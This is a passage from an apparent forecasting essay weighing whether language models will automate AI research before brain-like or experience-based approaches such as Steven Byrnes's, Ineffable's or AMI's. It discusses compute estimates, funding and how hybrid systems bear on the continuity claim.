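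He also expects it to need remarkably little computing power. His guess is that one consumer graphics chip could run a human-level system, and that training one from nothing would take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. By comparison, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that Byrnes revised in February 2026, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold saving takes

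8 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 80 months

or nearly seven years. Byrnes thinks a new method could bring a saving of that size all at once, because the steady improvement of language models comes from features that a brain-like system wouldn't share.

Going from a system that seems useless to a superintelligent one might then take two years at most, and possibly no time at all. Byrnes reasons that a language model reaches human-level knowledge quickly by copying people but struggles to go much further. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. By the time it could do useful research, it would have solved nearly all the difficult problems, and more training would make it better than people. He guesses that this last stage would take between zero and 30 person-years of research.

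If Byrnes is right, much of the evidence that the present design will last is weaker than it looks. One reason to expect it to last is that a rival would need years of engineering and several very large training runs. His method would need neither, so we could infer little about what will exist in 2028 from the lack of a visible rival in December 2026.

Part of this is plausible because the computing is affordable. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. A chip that did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 700,000 hours to do the same number. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $2 million, which many groups can afford.

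But a small genome shows only that a compact design exists, not that anyone is close to finding it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain. The program that trains a language model is also short, and most of the information in the trained model is in its weights. Neuroscientists still disagree about what the cortex computes, and many AI researchers have looked for a brain-like method without finding one.

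### What Byrnes says now

Byrnes no longer says that language models will "plateau", but he still thinks they will always be bad at some important things, however much they improve at others. In June 2026 he added a note to his 2023 essay, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, comparing language models to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess but will never take over the world.

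One of these is building new ideas on top of other new ideas for a long time. Byrnes explained this to the podcast host Liron Shapira in early 2026 with a thought experiment. If millions of people were put in a sealed world for thousands of years, they would invent language, science and a global economy. Byrnes thinks that millions of language models in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data, would not do the same. They might well think of one new mathematical concept, but he doubts that they could work with it for months and then build further concepts on it, because all the new knowledge would be in the text they were reading and not in their weights.

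An AI laboratory's experiments, however, produce new information every day, and developers can train the next model on it. Shapira raised a similar objection, suggesting software that takes notes on the AI's work and starts another training run every few days. Byrnes replied that people shouldn't read too much into progress on coding, because AI companies had spent so much on specialised data and practice tasks for it.

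When applied to AI research, his reply partly undermines his position. If language models become good at whatever companies spend billions training them to do, they have a good chance of becoming good at AI research, which those companies want to automate more than almost anything else. The interview also took place before the AI proofs of autumn 2026. The models that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture built on their own new results, though for three days rather than months.

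These proofs don't refute a narrower claim that Byrnes made in June 2026, that language models would always be worse than people at the kind of research needed to invent a new approach to AI. He expects them to help as programming libraries do, without doing the thinking. A company could automate everything its researchers do today and still not have a system that could make such an invention. That company would still meet the definition of full automation used here, which is about replacing a laboratory's present staff.

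Byrnes's own dates also leave time for language models to get there first. In the same month, he guessed that the new approach would take 5 to 25 years, though he wouldn't rule out a shorter or longer wait. If it had a 10% chance of arriving within five years, spread evenly over that period, its chance of arriving in the next 18 months would be about 3%. Byrnes would still bet against the continuity claim, because he expects language models to fall short however long they have.

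### Money and time

AMI and Ineffable have raised about $2.1 billion between them. That is less than six weeks of OpenAI's revenue, which had reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. OpenAI doesn't spend all its revenue on research, and the new companies don't have to serve millions of users, but they still can't afford the largest experiments.

The rival companies are also very young. Silver registered Ineffable in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. If language models automated AI research by mid-2028, he would have had about two and a half years to build a system that could run a laboratory. His best-known systems took less time to master a game, but games have fixed rules and a clear winner.

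Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Jerry Tworek's Core Automation are also looking for something beyond today's language models. Between them, these companies are trying several ideas, which makes it more likely that one will work. If language models stopped improving at research, they would have far longer to catch up and could attract chips and researchers more easily.

### When the approaches combine

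Silver and Sutton gave AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as an early example of learning from experience. AlphaProof produced 100 million formal proofs through reinforcement learning, with a proof checker marking its attempts. But it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and a language model pretrained on human text.

World models and language models have also begun to merge. Meta connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. In 2025 Meta also released Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights that learned from records of programs running. It predicts how a program's memory changes from line to line, which is more useful for AI research than understanding a physical scene.

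In 2025, LeCun and colleagues published LLM-JEPA, a method for training language models that combines the usual next-token prediction with a second goal, such as predicting the representation of a piece of code from the representation of its English description.

| Combination | Effect on the continuity claim |
|---|---|
| A language model consults a world model as a tool | The loose claim holds |
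| A video model feeds its representations to a language model, as with V-JEPA 2 | The loose claim holds |
| A language model learns to predict what programs do, as with Code World Model | All five parts can hold |
| A language model gets a JEPA-style goal during training | All five parts can hold |
| A language model does most of its learning by reinforcement learning, as with AlphaProof | The loose claim holds if the system still depends on its pretraining |
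| A planner trained without human text chooses the experiments, and language models carry them out | The claim fails at full automation if the laboratory can't run without the planner |
| A superlearner starts from nothing and later reads human papers | The claim fails, because the system never pretrained on text |

The hardest case to classify would be a language model whose developer gradually replaced pretraining with learning from experience. To find out whether the system still needed pretraining, someone would have to train it without any and see whether it still learned to do research. A company that already had a working automated researcher would have little reason to pay for that experiment.
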